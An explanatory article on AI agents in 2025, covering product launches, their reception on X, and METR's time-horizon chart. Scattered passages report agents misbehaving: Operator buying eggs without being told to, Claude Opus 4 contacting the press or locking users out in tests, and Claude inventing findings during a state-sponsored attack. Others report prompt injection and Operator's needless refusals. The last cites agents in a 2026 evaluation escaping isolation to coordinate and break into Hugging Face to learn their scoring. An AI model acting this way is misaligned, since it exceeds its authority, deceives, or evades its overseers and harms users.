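# AI agents on X in 2025: product launches, METR's time-horizon chart and the developer slowdown study

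## What was the "year of agents", and what part did X play in it?

"The year of agents" was AI companies' slogan for 2025. Until then, most people knew large language models through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which reply to typed questions with text. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses again until it has finished the task. OpenAI released three such products that year (Operator, Deep Research and ChatGPT agent), Anthropic released Claude Code, and a Chinese-founded startup released Manus. Much of the argument over whether they worked took place on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Users there also argued over two studies by the research nonprofit METR. One charted the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and the other tested whether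 AI tools speed up programmers.

### Booking a table

Suppose someone wants a restaurant table for two at seven tonight. A chatbot without tools can suggest restaurants, explain how booking sites work or draft an email, but the person still has to open the site, find a free slot and book it.

OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that controls a browser, on 23 January 2025. In the launch broadcast, transcribed in GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025), a presenter asked it for a 7 pm table at Beretta, a San Francisco restaurant, through the booking site OpenTable. Operator opened a browser on a remote server, went to the site and searched for the restaurant. OpenTable had set the location to Virginia, so Operator changed it to San Francisco, which the presenter's stored instructions named as home. No table was free at 7:00, so Operator offered 7:45 and asked before booking. The presenter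 agreed, but by then the 7:45 table had gone too, and they moved on to 8:15.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a model that operates a computer in a repeating cycle. The model receives a screenshot, reasons in words about the next step, taking earlier screenshots and actions into account, and then clicks, scrolls or types. It then receives a new screenshot showing the result, and continues until it judges that the task is complete or that it needs the user, for instance to enter login details.

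An early error can spoil a long task even if every later step is correct. If Operator had missed the Virginia error, it might have found another restaurant, chosen the right time and number of seats, and asked the presenter to confirm a table on the wrong side of the country. A reader can discard a chatbot's mistake, whereas an agent bases its next action on the last one. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers, warns of "the potential for compounding errors" and recommends extensive testing in closed environments.

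If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and nothing repairs its mistakes, its chance of getting *n* steps right in a row is *p* to the power of *n*. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since agents do repair some errors (Operator fixed the city) and some steps matter far more than others. It still explains how a model that rarely gets a single question wrong can often fail at a task with many steps.

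OpenAI's own trials of Operator's model gave similarly uneven results. In ten attempts at each task, the model built a shopping list in a to-do app ten times, but found a suitable townhouse on a property site only three times. It found a London concert hall eight times when the prompt gave the hours and mentioned the site's filters, but only three times without those hints. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about demonstrations, because whoever writes the prompt has a good deal of influence over the result.

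### One word, several meanings

People used the word "agent" to mean different things in 2025. The software developer Simon Willison once asked for definitions on Twitter and collected 211 of them. By the time he published *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (September 2025), he had settled on one based on large language models (LLMs): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's definition is a little narrower. It calls a system an "agent" only if the model directs its own process, and a "workflow" if a programmer has fixed the path in advance.

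OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a looser definition at the Operator launch, describing agents as systems that "can do work for you independently". Willison said OpenAI caused the most confusion that he knew of, because it used the word for that broad idea, for a browser tool inside ChatGPT and for a set of programming libraries. He was most critical of a meaning common among business executives, an agent that replaces an employee, which he called science fiction.

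Whether 2025 was the "year of agents" depends on how "agent" is defined. Operator met the loop definition when it launched in January, so by that standard the year of agents had already arrived. The standard is much harder to meet if an agent has to be something a company could hire in place of a person.

### Where the slogan came from

OpenAI's chief financial officer claimed some credit for the phrase on her company's behalf. In remarks that TelecomTalk reproduced, she called 2025 "the year of agents" and said OpenAI had started talking about it in the third or fourth quarter of 2024. "It's now become the term the industry is using," she added. Her account is weak evidence of who said it first, because she was crediting her own company, but it does place the phrase in corporate messaging before any of the five products existed.

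The most quoted prediction came from *Reflections*, an essay Altman posted on his blog on the evening of 5 January 2025, California time. He wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", with a real effect on what businesses produce. He hedged the prediction with "We believe" as well as "may". He was less cautious in the sentence before it, where he wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any intellectual task a human can.

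Other executives were less guarded. On 6 January Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the CES trade show in Las Vegas that "the age of AI Agentics is here". Seipel reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI agents are 'a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity'* (2025) that Huang called agents "the new digital workforce" and expected corporate IT departments to become HR departments for them. A few days later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have an AI able to work as a mid-level engineer.

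OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, made a much smaller promise at Davos on 21 January. He said that ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling in forms and making restaurant reservations. He had "no question" about those. Axios headlined its report *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), a stronger claim than any it quoted from Weil, who put the industry "just on the verge" of agents. Two days after Weil spoke, OpenAI opened its Operator demonstration with a restaurant reservation.

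So the slogan covered forecasts of very different sizes, from agents that could book dinner to agents that could do a software engineer's work, and everyone making them had something to sell. The forecasts also kept changing. In an essay of 9 February, Altman (2025) wrote that agents "will eventually feel like virtual co-workers", and imagined a coding agent that could handle tasks of up to a couple of days under close human supervision. He expected most people to spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024. By 10 June he was writing that the year had already "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, written a year after the first essay, the computer scientist Cal Newport treated the January sentence as a bold prediction that had failed.

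### "Cut your expectations 100x"

In mid-January, expectations far exceeded what the products could do, and OpenAI's staff helped to raise them. The OpenAI researcher Stephen McAleer posted that month that he missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. Readers took this and similar teasers as hints of a secret breakthrough. The writer Gwern Branwen then argued that OpenAI's new reasoning models could produce training data for their successors, and that the company might have reached the point where its AI could improve itself.

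On Friday 17 January, another OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, pushed back in a post on X. "Lots of vague AI hype on social media these days," he wrote, adding that plenty of research problems remained unsolved and that OpenAI had not achieved superintelligence.

Two days later, a column on the news site Axios raised expectations further. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would within weeks announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" for complex human tasks. It imagined, for example, an agent that could design, test and deliver new payment software on a single instruction. According to the column, OpenAI employees were telling friends that they felt "both jazzed and spooked", and Altman had a closed-door briefing with US officials scheduled for 30 January. The column also acknowledged that the AI world is full of hype, that investors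 gain from it, and that models' tendency to make things up becomes a bigger problem once they can act. Fortune (2025) called the story "rather breathless".

On Monday 20 January, Altman posted, "Twitter hype is out of control again." He wrote that OpenAI was not going to deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it". At the end of the post, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025), he promised "some very cool stuff" and asked people to "pls chill and cut your expectations 100x!"

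In the post, Altman denied having AGI. He did not mention the Axios column, which had appeared the day before, or agents, and he withdrew nothing he had said about agents joining the workforce. Nolan, in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (2025), attributed the post to rumours on X that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI, and traced those to the staff teasers and to Branwen. The rumours were older than the column, since Brown was already answering them on the Friday. The column may well have added to the pressure, but neither Nolan nor The Decoder names it as the cause.

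Three days after the post, OpenAI launched Operator. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described it as a "research preview" that still had trouble with slideshows and calendars. It is unclear whether Axios' sources meant Operator, Deep Research or something else.

### What a post on X can prove

The January episode shows most of what X contributed to the year. Companies announced products there and posted videos of them working. Manus at first admitted users by invitation, so people asked publicly for access codes. Researchers posted charts, which others copied without the captions. Founders and researchers also replied to posts themselves and sometimes disagreed with one another. One OpenAI researcher hinted at superintelligence and another told the public that the company did not have it, a disagreement that a press release would probably not have shown.

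A surviving post is good evidence that a named person published certain words on a certain day. Altman's post shows that OpenAI's chief executive publicly denied having AGI on 20 January 2025, but it cannot show what was in OpenAI's laboratories. Press accounts may not preserve a post's exact wording. Nolan paraphrased the last line and left out "pls chill", which conveyed much of the tone, while The Decoder printed the line beside an image of the post.

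Posts are poor evidence of what most people thought. Those that reach a news story or newsletter got there because somebody found them striking, and X tends to show popular posts to still more people. A view count records how often X displayed a post, not how many people agreed with it, and it can keep rising while the post stays up, so an undated count means little. People delete posts that age badly, and someone who tried an agent and found it middling probably wrote nothing. Willison's 211 definitions have the same weakness as a survey. They show how widely usage varied among people inclined to answer a software blogger, but not how common each usage was.

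Limited access also distorted people's impressions of Operator. On its first day it was open only to American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, as Willison noted in *Introducing Operator* (2025). Everyone else on X had to rely on the video and other people's reports. OpenAI's broadcast was fairly candid. A presenter conceded that Operator makes mistakes, "sometimes embarrassing ones", and viewers saw the table being lost live. But a clip that ended when Operator offered 7:45 would have made it look faultless.

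### METR and the calendar of 2025

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI agents under controlled conditions to measure what they can do on their own. It is concerned with dangerous autonomy, and its first public report, in July 2023, set out how to assess whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to unfamiliar obstacles. In March 2025, two weeks before its time-horizon chart appeared, METR reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 showed no dangerous autonomous capabilities beyond those of existing models.

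The five products and METR's two publications came out in this order:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 January | OpenAI launches Operator, an agent that controls a web browser. |
| Early February | OpenAI launches Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes a report with sources. |
| Late February | Anthropic releases a preview of Claude Code, a programming agent that runs from the command line. |
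| Early March | Manus, a general-purpose agent from a Chinese-founded startup, opens by invitation. |
| 19 March | METR publishes *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, with its time-horizon chart. |
| 10 July | METR publishes its randomized trial of AI tools among experienced open-source developers. |
| 17 July | OpenAI builds Operator into ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent. |

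## How did X receive Operator, Deep Research, Manus, Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent?

### Operator

Within days of Operator's launch, American subscribers were posting screen recordings on X of tasks more ambitious than booking a table. The Decoder's *Early users put OpenAI's ChatGPT Operator to the test with real-world tasks* collected several. One user uploaded a CV, and Operator slowly found a matching job listing. Chris Koerner had it message people on Facebook Marketplace to offer a $200 piano pickup service and log the messages in a spreadsheet. Rowan Cheung, who runs an AI newsletter, showed it reaching Reddit content through Bing's search results when Reddit appeared to block it.

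Most complaints were about speed and supervision. A Reddit user asked the agent for contact details for 50 financial YouTubers and gave up after 20 minutes with 18 entries, which contained wrong information. A Bloomberg reporter quoted by Futurism said the agent needed a "lot of adult supervision". Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) objected that every task in OpenAI's demonstrations was already easy without an agent. If a person can order groceries in a few minutes, an agent that takes longer and needs watching doesn't save them any time.

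Operator could also cost users money. Geoffrey Fowler, in a Washington Post column that the NZ Herald reprinted, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. It found some for $5.99, but the site had a $20 minimum order, so it moved on to the grocery service Instacart, where Fowler had a saved credit card. Fowler walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later the card's app reported a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, though Fowler had never told it to buy anything, and tips and fees brought the bill to $31. OpenAI admitted that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

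OpenAI had more or less predicted this kind of accident. Its *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report published at launch, describes a test in which the model was given 100 everyday tasks with no safeguards. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask before it bought or sent anything. On a test set of 607 tasks, it asked 92% of the times it should have.

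OpenAI also warned that a user might ask Operator for something harmful, or that a website might contain hidden instructions that the agent would obey as if they came from its user. Security researchers call the latter prompt injection, and Willison considered it unsolved. OpenAI tuned the model to be especially cautious, which made it less useful. On one standard test, Operator avoided needless refusals 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

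### Deep Research

Deep Research, which OpenAI launched on 2 February, was much better received. It asks the user to clarify their question, searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes, adjusting its search as it reads, and then writes a long report with citations. Casey Newton tested it for Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* by asking how publishers could benefit from the Fediverse, a group of linked social networks. The agent asked Newton four questions and delivered 4,955 words five minutes later. Newton thought Operator "felt like a tech demo", whereas people could start using Deep Research at once.

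Zvi Mowshowitz's *We're in Deep Research* collects reactions to Deep Research from its first days, most of them from X. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who had early access, called its reports on two cancer cases "simply impeccable". Siqi Chen, whose daughter had a rare brain tumour, wrote that the $200 subscription was already worth more than the $150,000 Chen was paying a private research team. The economist Kevin Bryan had it draft a paper on an 1890 tariff and said he had refereed worse papers.

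X users liked agents that wrote reports more than agents that clicked through websites, for a few reasons. Research takes people hours, so even a slow agent saves time. Mistakes in a report also do less harm, because a wrong sentence has no effect until somebody acts on it, while a wrong click may already have bought something. And many of the people posting about AI on X read and write for a living, so an agent that wrote reports could help with their own jobs.

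The last reason is that a false statement in a fluent report is harder to spot than a click on the wrong button, because the reader has to know the subject. One tester in Mowshowitz's roundup, writing about a subfield he knew well, judged the report 90% coherent summary and 10% nonsense that an outsider could not have detected. Another user, Siebe, warned people who praised summaries of unfamiliar fields: "You don't have the expertise to judge that." Platformer caught the agent claiming that Google had copied the product from OpenAI, though Google's version came out first. The praise in Understanding AI's *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* is stronger evidence because it came from professionals, including an antitrust lawyer who "would use this model professionally".

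In his most quoted claim about Deep Research, Altman posted that his "very approximate vibe" was that it could handle "a single-digit percentage" of the world's economically valuable tasks. R&D World printed the claim without the word "vibe", which made it sound like an estimate. Every's *Does OpenAI's Deep Research Put Me Out of a Job?* (2025) calculated that 5% would equal 8.2 million American workers, assuming each task represents one job. The figure depends almost entirely on that assumption, but most jobs consist of many tasks. A researcher who no longer does the first search still has to decide what to ask and whether to believe the answer.

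Altman did not list the tasks or say how to count them, so nobody could test the figure. Mowshowitz thought 1% was plausible with skilled use, but would have said the same of older models. Respondents to a poll put the share between 0.1% and 1%. The forecaster Peter Wildeford found that the agent could replace one or two hours of initial desk research in about ten minutes, but said it would not replace even a research assistant. When another user teased him for setting the bar so high, he replied that "the hype is honestly that level here on Twitter right now".

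The safety complaint was that OpenAI launched Deep Research without a system card, even though it ran on a version of o3, a more powerful model than any the company had yet released. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected on X. The next day the company added a note to *Introducing deep research* (2025) saying that it had tested the model and rated it "Medium" risk, and promising a card when subscribers on cheaper plans got access. Mowshowitz thought that was too late, since anyone with $200 could already use the agent. OpenAI published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February.

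### Manus

Manus got the wildest reception of the year. Butterfly Effect, a startup with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, previewed it on 5–6 March with a video in which it screened CVs, researched property and analysed stocks. Users typed in a task, which Manus split among specialised sub-agents and carried out on a remote computer. The company also reported that Manus scored higher than Deep Research on GAIA, a test of practical questions. That score calls for some caution because OpenAI had warned a month earlier that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online.

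Rowan Cheung opened a thread on X about Manus with "I think China's second DeepSeek moment is here". DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose cheap reasoning model had alarmed American investors in January. Maginative reproduced other posts from 8 March. The investor Deedy Das called Manus "the AI agent we were promised" and said it did two weeks of professional work on Tesla's stock in about an hour. Andrew Wilkinson, another investor, said he felt he had "time travelled six months into the future". Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey also praised it, and the policy researcher Dean Ball called it the most sophisticated computer-using AI.

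As with Operator, few people reading about Manus could check the claims, because access was by invitation only. Manus's product partner, Zhang Tao, blamed limited server capacity. The company's Discord server grew to more than 138,000 members within days, and resellers in China were reportedly asking thousands of dollars for invitation codes. Whether or not the company intended it, the shortage helped Manus because an invitation became something to show off.

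Manus did badly at errands when TechCrunch's Kyle Wiggers got access to it. He asked it to order a fried chicken sandwich from a nearby restaurant. It crashed on the first attempt, and on the second it found a sandwich but could not finish the order. Instead of booking a flight to Japan, it gave him links, some of them broken. It also failed to reserve a restaurant table. The company replied that the point of a closed test was to find such faults. Wiggers also noted that a video circulating widely on X as a Manus demonstration did not show Manus, which its co-founder Yichao "Peak" Ji confirmed.

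Das and Wilkinson may still have reported their experiences accurately despite these failures. They had asked for research and analysis, which Deep Research did well, while Wiggers had asked for the kind of transaction that Operator failed to complete. The same product could seem impressive or broken depending on the task a tester chose.

Then a user on X asked Manus for the files in one of its system folders, and it provided them. The user posted that Manus was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with 29 tools and an open-source program for controlling a browser. Ji publicly confirmed most of this. He wrote that Manus used Claude along with versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that the company had adapted, and that every user could access the files. He disputed the user's claim that Manus did not use multiple agents. So the comparison with DeepSeek was wrong in an important respect, because DeepSeek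 had trained a competitive model of its own, while Manus had built a popular product largely on an American one. Manus was still an achievement, and its popularity was slightly awkward for Anthropic and OpenAI because their own agents had caused less excitement.

People worried about who would be liable for Manus's mistakes and who could see the data it was given. Schneider discussed liability in *Manus: A DeepSeek Moment?*, a podcast episode with Ball among the guests. The law had not settled whether the user, the startup or the company that supplied the model would bear the loss if an agent sent money to the wrong place. Chinese ownership made people more nervous about privacy, because an agent is most useful when it has access to the user's files and passwords. In an enthusiastic post, Wilkinson described giving Manus a folder of information about 20 applicants for a chief executive's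 job when the product was only a few days old.

Americans had worried about Manus because it was Chinese. The startup behind it became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, and Meta acquired it on 29 December. In April 2026 Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase, which had cost more than $2 billion, as Reuters reported in *AI startup Manus to go independent again as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Beijing acted on national security grounds, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By September the founding team was running Manus independently again, as TechNode reported in *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Yu (2026), in *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, described it as competing in China again.

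### Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February, a week and a half before the Manus preview, and it drew far less attention. It works in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A programmer describes a change, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. By default it asks permission before it edits a file or runs most commands. Anthropic opened it to general use in May, and by November it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. It spread because programmers could try it on their own code and see within minutes whether the tests passed.

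The main alarm on X was about the underlying model, Claude Opus 4. On 22 May, the day Anthropic released it, the company's researcher Sam Bowman posted that if the model thought someone was doing something egregiously immoral, such as faking data in a drug trial, it would use command-line tools to contact the press or regulators, or lock the person out of their systems. Many readers thought this was an intended feature. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called it a betrayal of trust and told Anthropic to switch it off.

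The behaviour was real, but it occurred in tests described in Anthropic's system card, where the model had a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing and an instruction along the lines of "take initiative". Bowman deleted the post, saying that people were taking it out of context, and said the behaviour was not a new feature and could not happen in normal use. His reassurance was mostly fair. However, Claude Code users also give Claude a command line, so one of the test conditions was ordinary, and Anthropic reported that Opus 4 acted this way more readily than earlier models.

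In November Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few, with the AI carrying out most of the work. Claude had also exaggerated or invented some of its findings, which slowed the attackers down. On X, Senator Chris Murphy cited the news as a reason for urgent regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being played by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic stood to gain from being seen as the responsible company, but it was also admitting that the attackers had got past its safeguards.

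### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI combined its two earlier agents into ChatGPT Agent on 17 July. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it had Deep Research's ability to investigate, Operator's browser, a terminal for running code and links to services such as Google Drive. It could read about a subject, fill in a form and build a slideshow within one task. OpenAI said it would close the separate Operator site within weeks.

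Altman posted that watching ChatGPT Agent work was a "feel the AGI" moment. In another post the same day, he said he would describe it to his family as "cutting edge and experimental" and would not yet use it for anything high-stakes or with much personal information. He warned that attackers might trick agents in ways OpenAI could not predict, and advised people to give the agent only the access each task required. Chief executives rarely tell customers on launch day to keep a product away from their email unless a task requires it, and Altman deserves some credit for doing so.

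OpenAI also treated the agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the first time it had activated the safeguards for that level. It called this a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In January it had rated Operator "Low" for these risks, after the model succeeded at 1% of the relevant test tasks. The ratings are not quite comparable, because OpenAI based the first on a test result and the second on caution, but it had plainly become less confident that its agents were safe as they improved.

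The everyday complaints had barely changed since January. OpenAI's Isa Fulford told Wired that the agent took about an hour to order some cupcakes to her detailed specifications. Futurism criticized the rule that it must ask permission before doing anything consequential. The rule was inconvenient, but it was meant to prevent unapproved purchases like Fowler's eggs. The example that lasted was Newport's description of a video in which the agent spent fourteen minutes trying to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

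### The verdicts at the end of the year

In October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this was better described as the decade of agents than the year of agents. He said the agents of 2025 lacked too much. They could not use computers well or remember what people told them, and he expected fixing all this to take about ten years. After clips of the interview spread, he wrote on X that his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with those of people who dismissed AI altogether. Many sceptics who shared "decade of agents" as a put-down had overlooked his optimism.

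Newport and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were harsher. Newport called Altman's January prediction a failure and said agents' skill at programming had not carried over to other office work as the industry had hoped. Marcus had predicted on 1 January that companies would hype agents all year but that the agents would stay unreliable outside very narrow uses. In August he called them mostly a dud.

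By December, programmers were saying something different. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in late November, and over the holidays many people posted on X about what they had built with it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, posted that the agent had written all the code he had contributed in the previous thirty days. Cherny was promoting his own product, but Karpathy, who was not, now called Claude Code the first convincing demonstration of what an LLM agent looks like. On 26 December he posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

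Most of this disagreement disappears when each claim is about a specific product. Newport's drop-down menu example is good evidence about browser agents but little evidence about Claude Code, which works with text, can test its own output and makes changes that a programmer can reverse. The sceptics were right about the executives' January forecasts, which were about workers in general. Marcus's "very narrow" looks like the weakest part of their case, because software is a large industry and what happened there in December was more than a demo. Whether the tools made programmers faster is a separate question that posts on X could not settle.

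By late 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) described moving a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Earlier weaknesses had shrunk but remained. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads still worked about 3 to 4% of the time in OpenAI's tests. Greater ability had also brought a problem that was not the main concern when Operator launched. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board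 and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

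## What does METR's time-horizon chart show, and why was it shared so widely?

People who tried agents in 2025 gave them different tasks, so their reports on X were hard to compare. METR's chart of 19 March compared models released over six years by the length of the software tasks they could complete, measured by how long a skilled human would need. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

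### How METR measured a time horizon

METR first needed tasks of very different lengths. The revised version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), uses 170. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes a person about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The longest task takes 30 hours. A computer scores every answer.

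METR then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Next, METR ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

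p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task and *t* is the time a human needs for it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure chooses *h* and β to match the agent's successes and failures as closely as possible. With a larger β, the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

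Finally, METR plotted each model's *h* against its release date, using a logarithmic vertical axis so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The revised paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

The leading model in the version people shared in March was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of roughly an hour. That version did not include o3, and it had a broader title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR later added the word "Software", a useful correction because many readers had assumed the result covered every kind of task.

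### What a one-hour horizon means

Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. That makes the 80% horizon five times shorter, within the range of four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found. For the curve to pass through 80% at 12 minutes, β must be ln 4 ÷ ln 5, or about 0.86. The formula then gives the agent a 23% chance of success on a four-hour task.

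METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from one hour. At seven months per doubling, going from a one-hour horizon in March 2025 to a one-month horizon would take about 52 months, until the summer of 2029. At four months per doubling, it would take about 30 months, until September 2027. Shortening the doubling time by three months therefore moves the date forward by almost two years. Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation put the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

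METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new measurements, explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of the task. People often misread it as the time an agent can keep working. Agents that succeed at a two-hour task usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

An agent's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%, even when the task is as long as the agent's 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who delegates the same sort of job every day may therefore find the agent either dependable or useless.

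The chart compares agents with contractors who had never seen the projects before. When METR tested some of its own programming work, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues than the people who maintained the code. The agents' results were in line with what the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An experienced employee should therefore not expect a "two-hour" agent to replace two hours of their own work.

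### "Moore's Law for AI agents"

METR announced the result in a thread on X, describing "a kind of 'Moore's Law for AI agents'". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The phrase was easy to repeat and roughly fit the shape of the line. Unlike a transistor count, though, a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the tasks and people METR chose.

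Accounts such as AISafetyMemes, which posts warnings about AI catastrophe, shared the chart. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis collected posts that exaggerated it into a claim about all cognitive work. They complained that none of the posts they had seen considered whether a trend in software might not hold in other fields. METR had stated that limit in its paper, though in an August essay it expressed regret about how it had handled the chart's caveats.

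*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, helped spread METR's chart. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within a few years. *AI 2027* extended METR's trend and assumed that each doubling would come faster than the last, so that by March 2027 AI could do software tasks that take humans years, with 80% reliability. The forecast depends mostly on that assumption of faster doublings. Thomas Kwa, one of the METR paper's main authors, examined a later AI Futures model in a note that METR published in January 2026. He found that changing one number, which controls how quickly the doublings speed up, could move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

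According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The article also said that researchers, engineers and businesspeople had posted screenshots of the chart "to death" on X. By early 2026, general news outlets were following it too. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a tech world that sometimes seemed to follow each update closely.

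The chart was popular partly because it needs little explanation. Most people can't tell whether a rise from 60% to 70% on a programming test is important, but they know the difference between an hour's work and a week's. Readers could also extend the trend line to estimate when agents might be able to complete tasks of a given length.

The chart also appealed to people who wanted opposite things. An investor could see in it labour that would soon be cheap, while someone worried about catastrophe could see how little time was left to prepare. Neither had much reason to dwell on the error bars. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recount in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that one writer compared the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped alert the world to climate change. They add that the chart helped build support for slowing AI down, including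 from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Marcus and Davis thought the vertical axis, which shows how long tasks take humans, was arbitrary. Two tasks can take a person the same amount of time even if one is trivial for an AI and the other is impossible. The chart may therefore reflect which tasks the researchers picked more than what the AI can do.

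This objection is overstated for METR's own tasks. Models succeeded less often at tasks that took humans longer, and the relationship was fairly strong. That relationship is much weaker elsewhere. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and its models' success at them, and Kwa wrote in his note that he still did not know why.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested the chart's time axis by reanalysing METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with each doubling. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

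Nguyen and Fithian's analysis changed the estimates for several older models, but they did not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted a rescaled direct measure of each model's ability instead of its time horizon, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR seems to have measured a real and rapid improvement, but the conversion of that improvement into hours is less certain. Nguyen and Fithian saw no guarantee that the conversion would hold for tasks longer than those METR had tested.

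### Software, messiness and reliability

METR's chart covers software tasks. When METR later applied its method to other fields, it found similar exponential trends, but the horizons varied widely in length. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. That fits how products fared in 2025, the "year of agents", when Claude Code became popular with programmers and browser agents struggled with drop-down menus.

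Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear instructions, don't involve colleagues and can be scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. That similar rate is METR's best reply to the objection that its tasks are too tidy, though even its messiest tasks were fairly neat compared with ordinary office work. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged all of their work instead of relying on automatic scoring.

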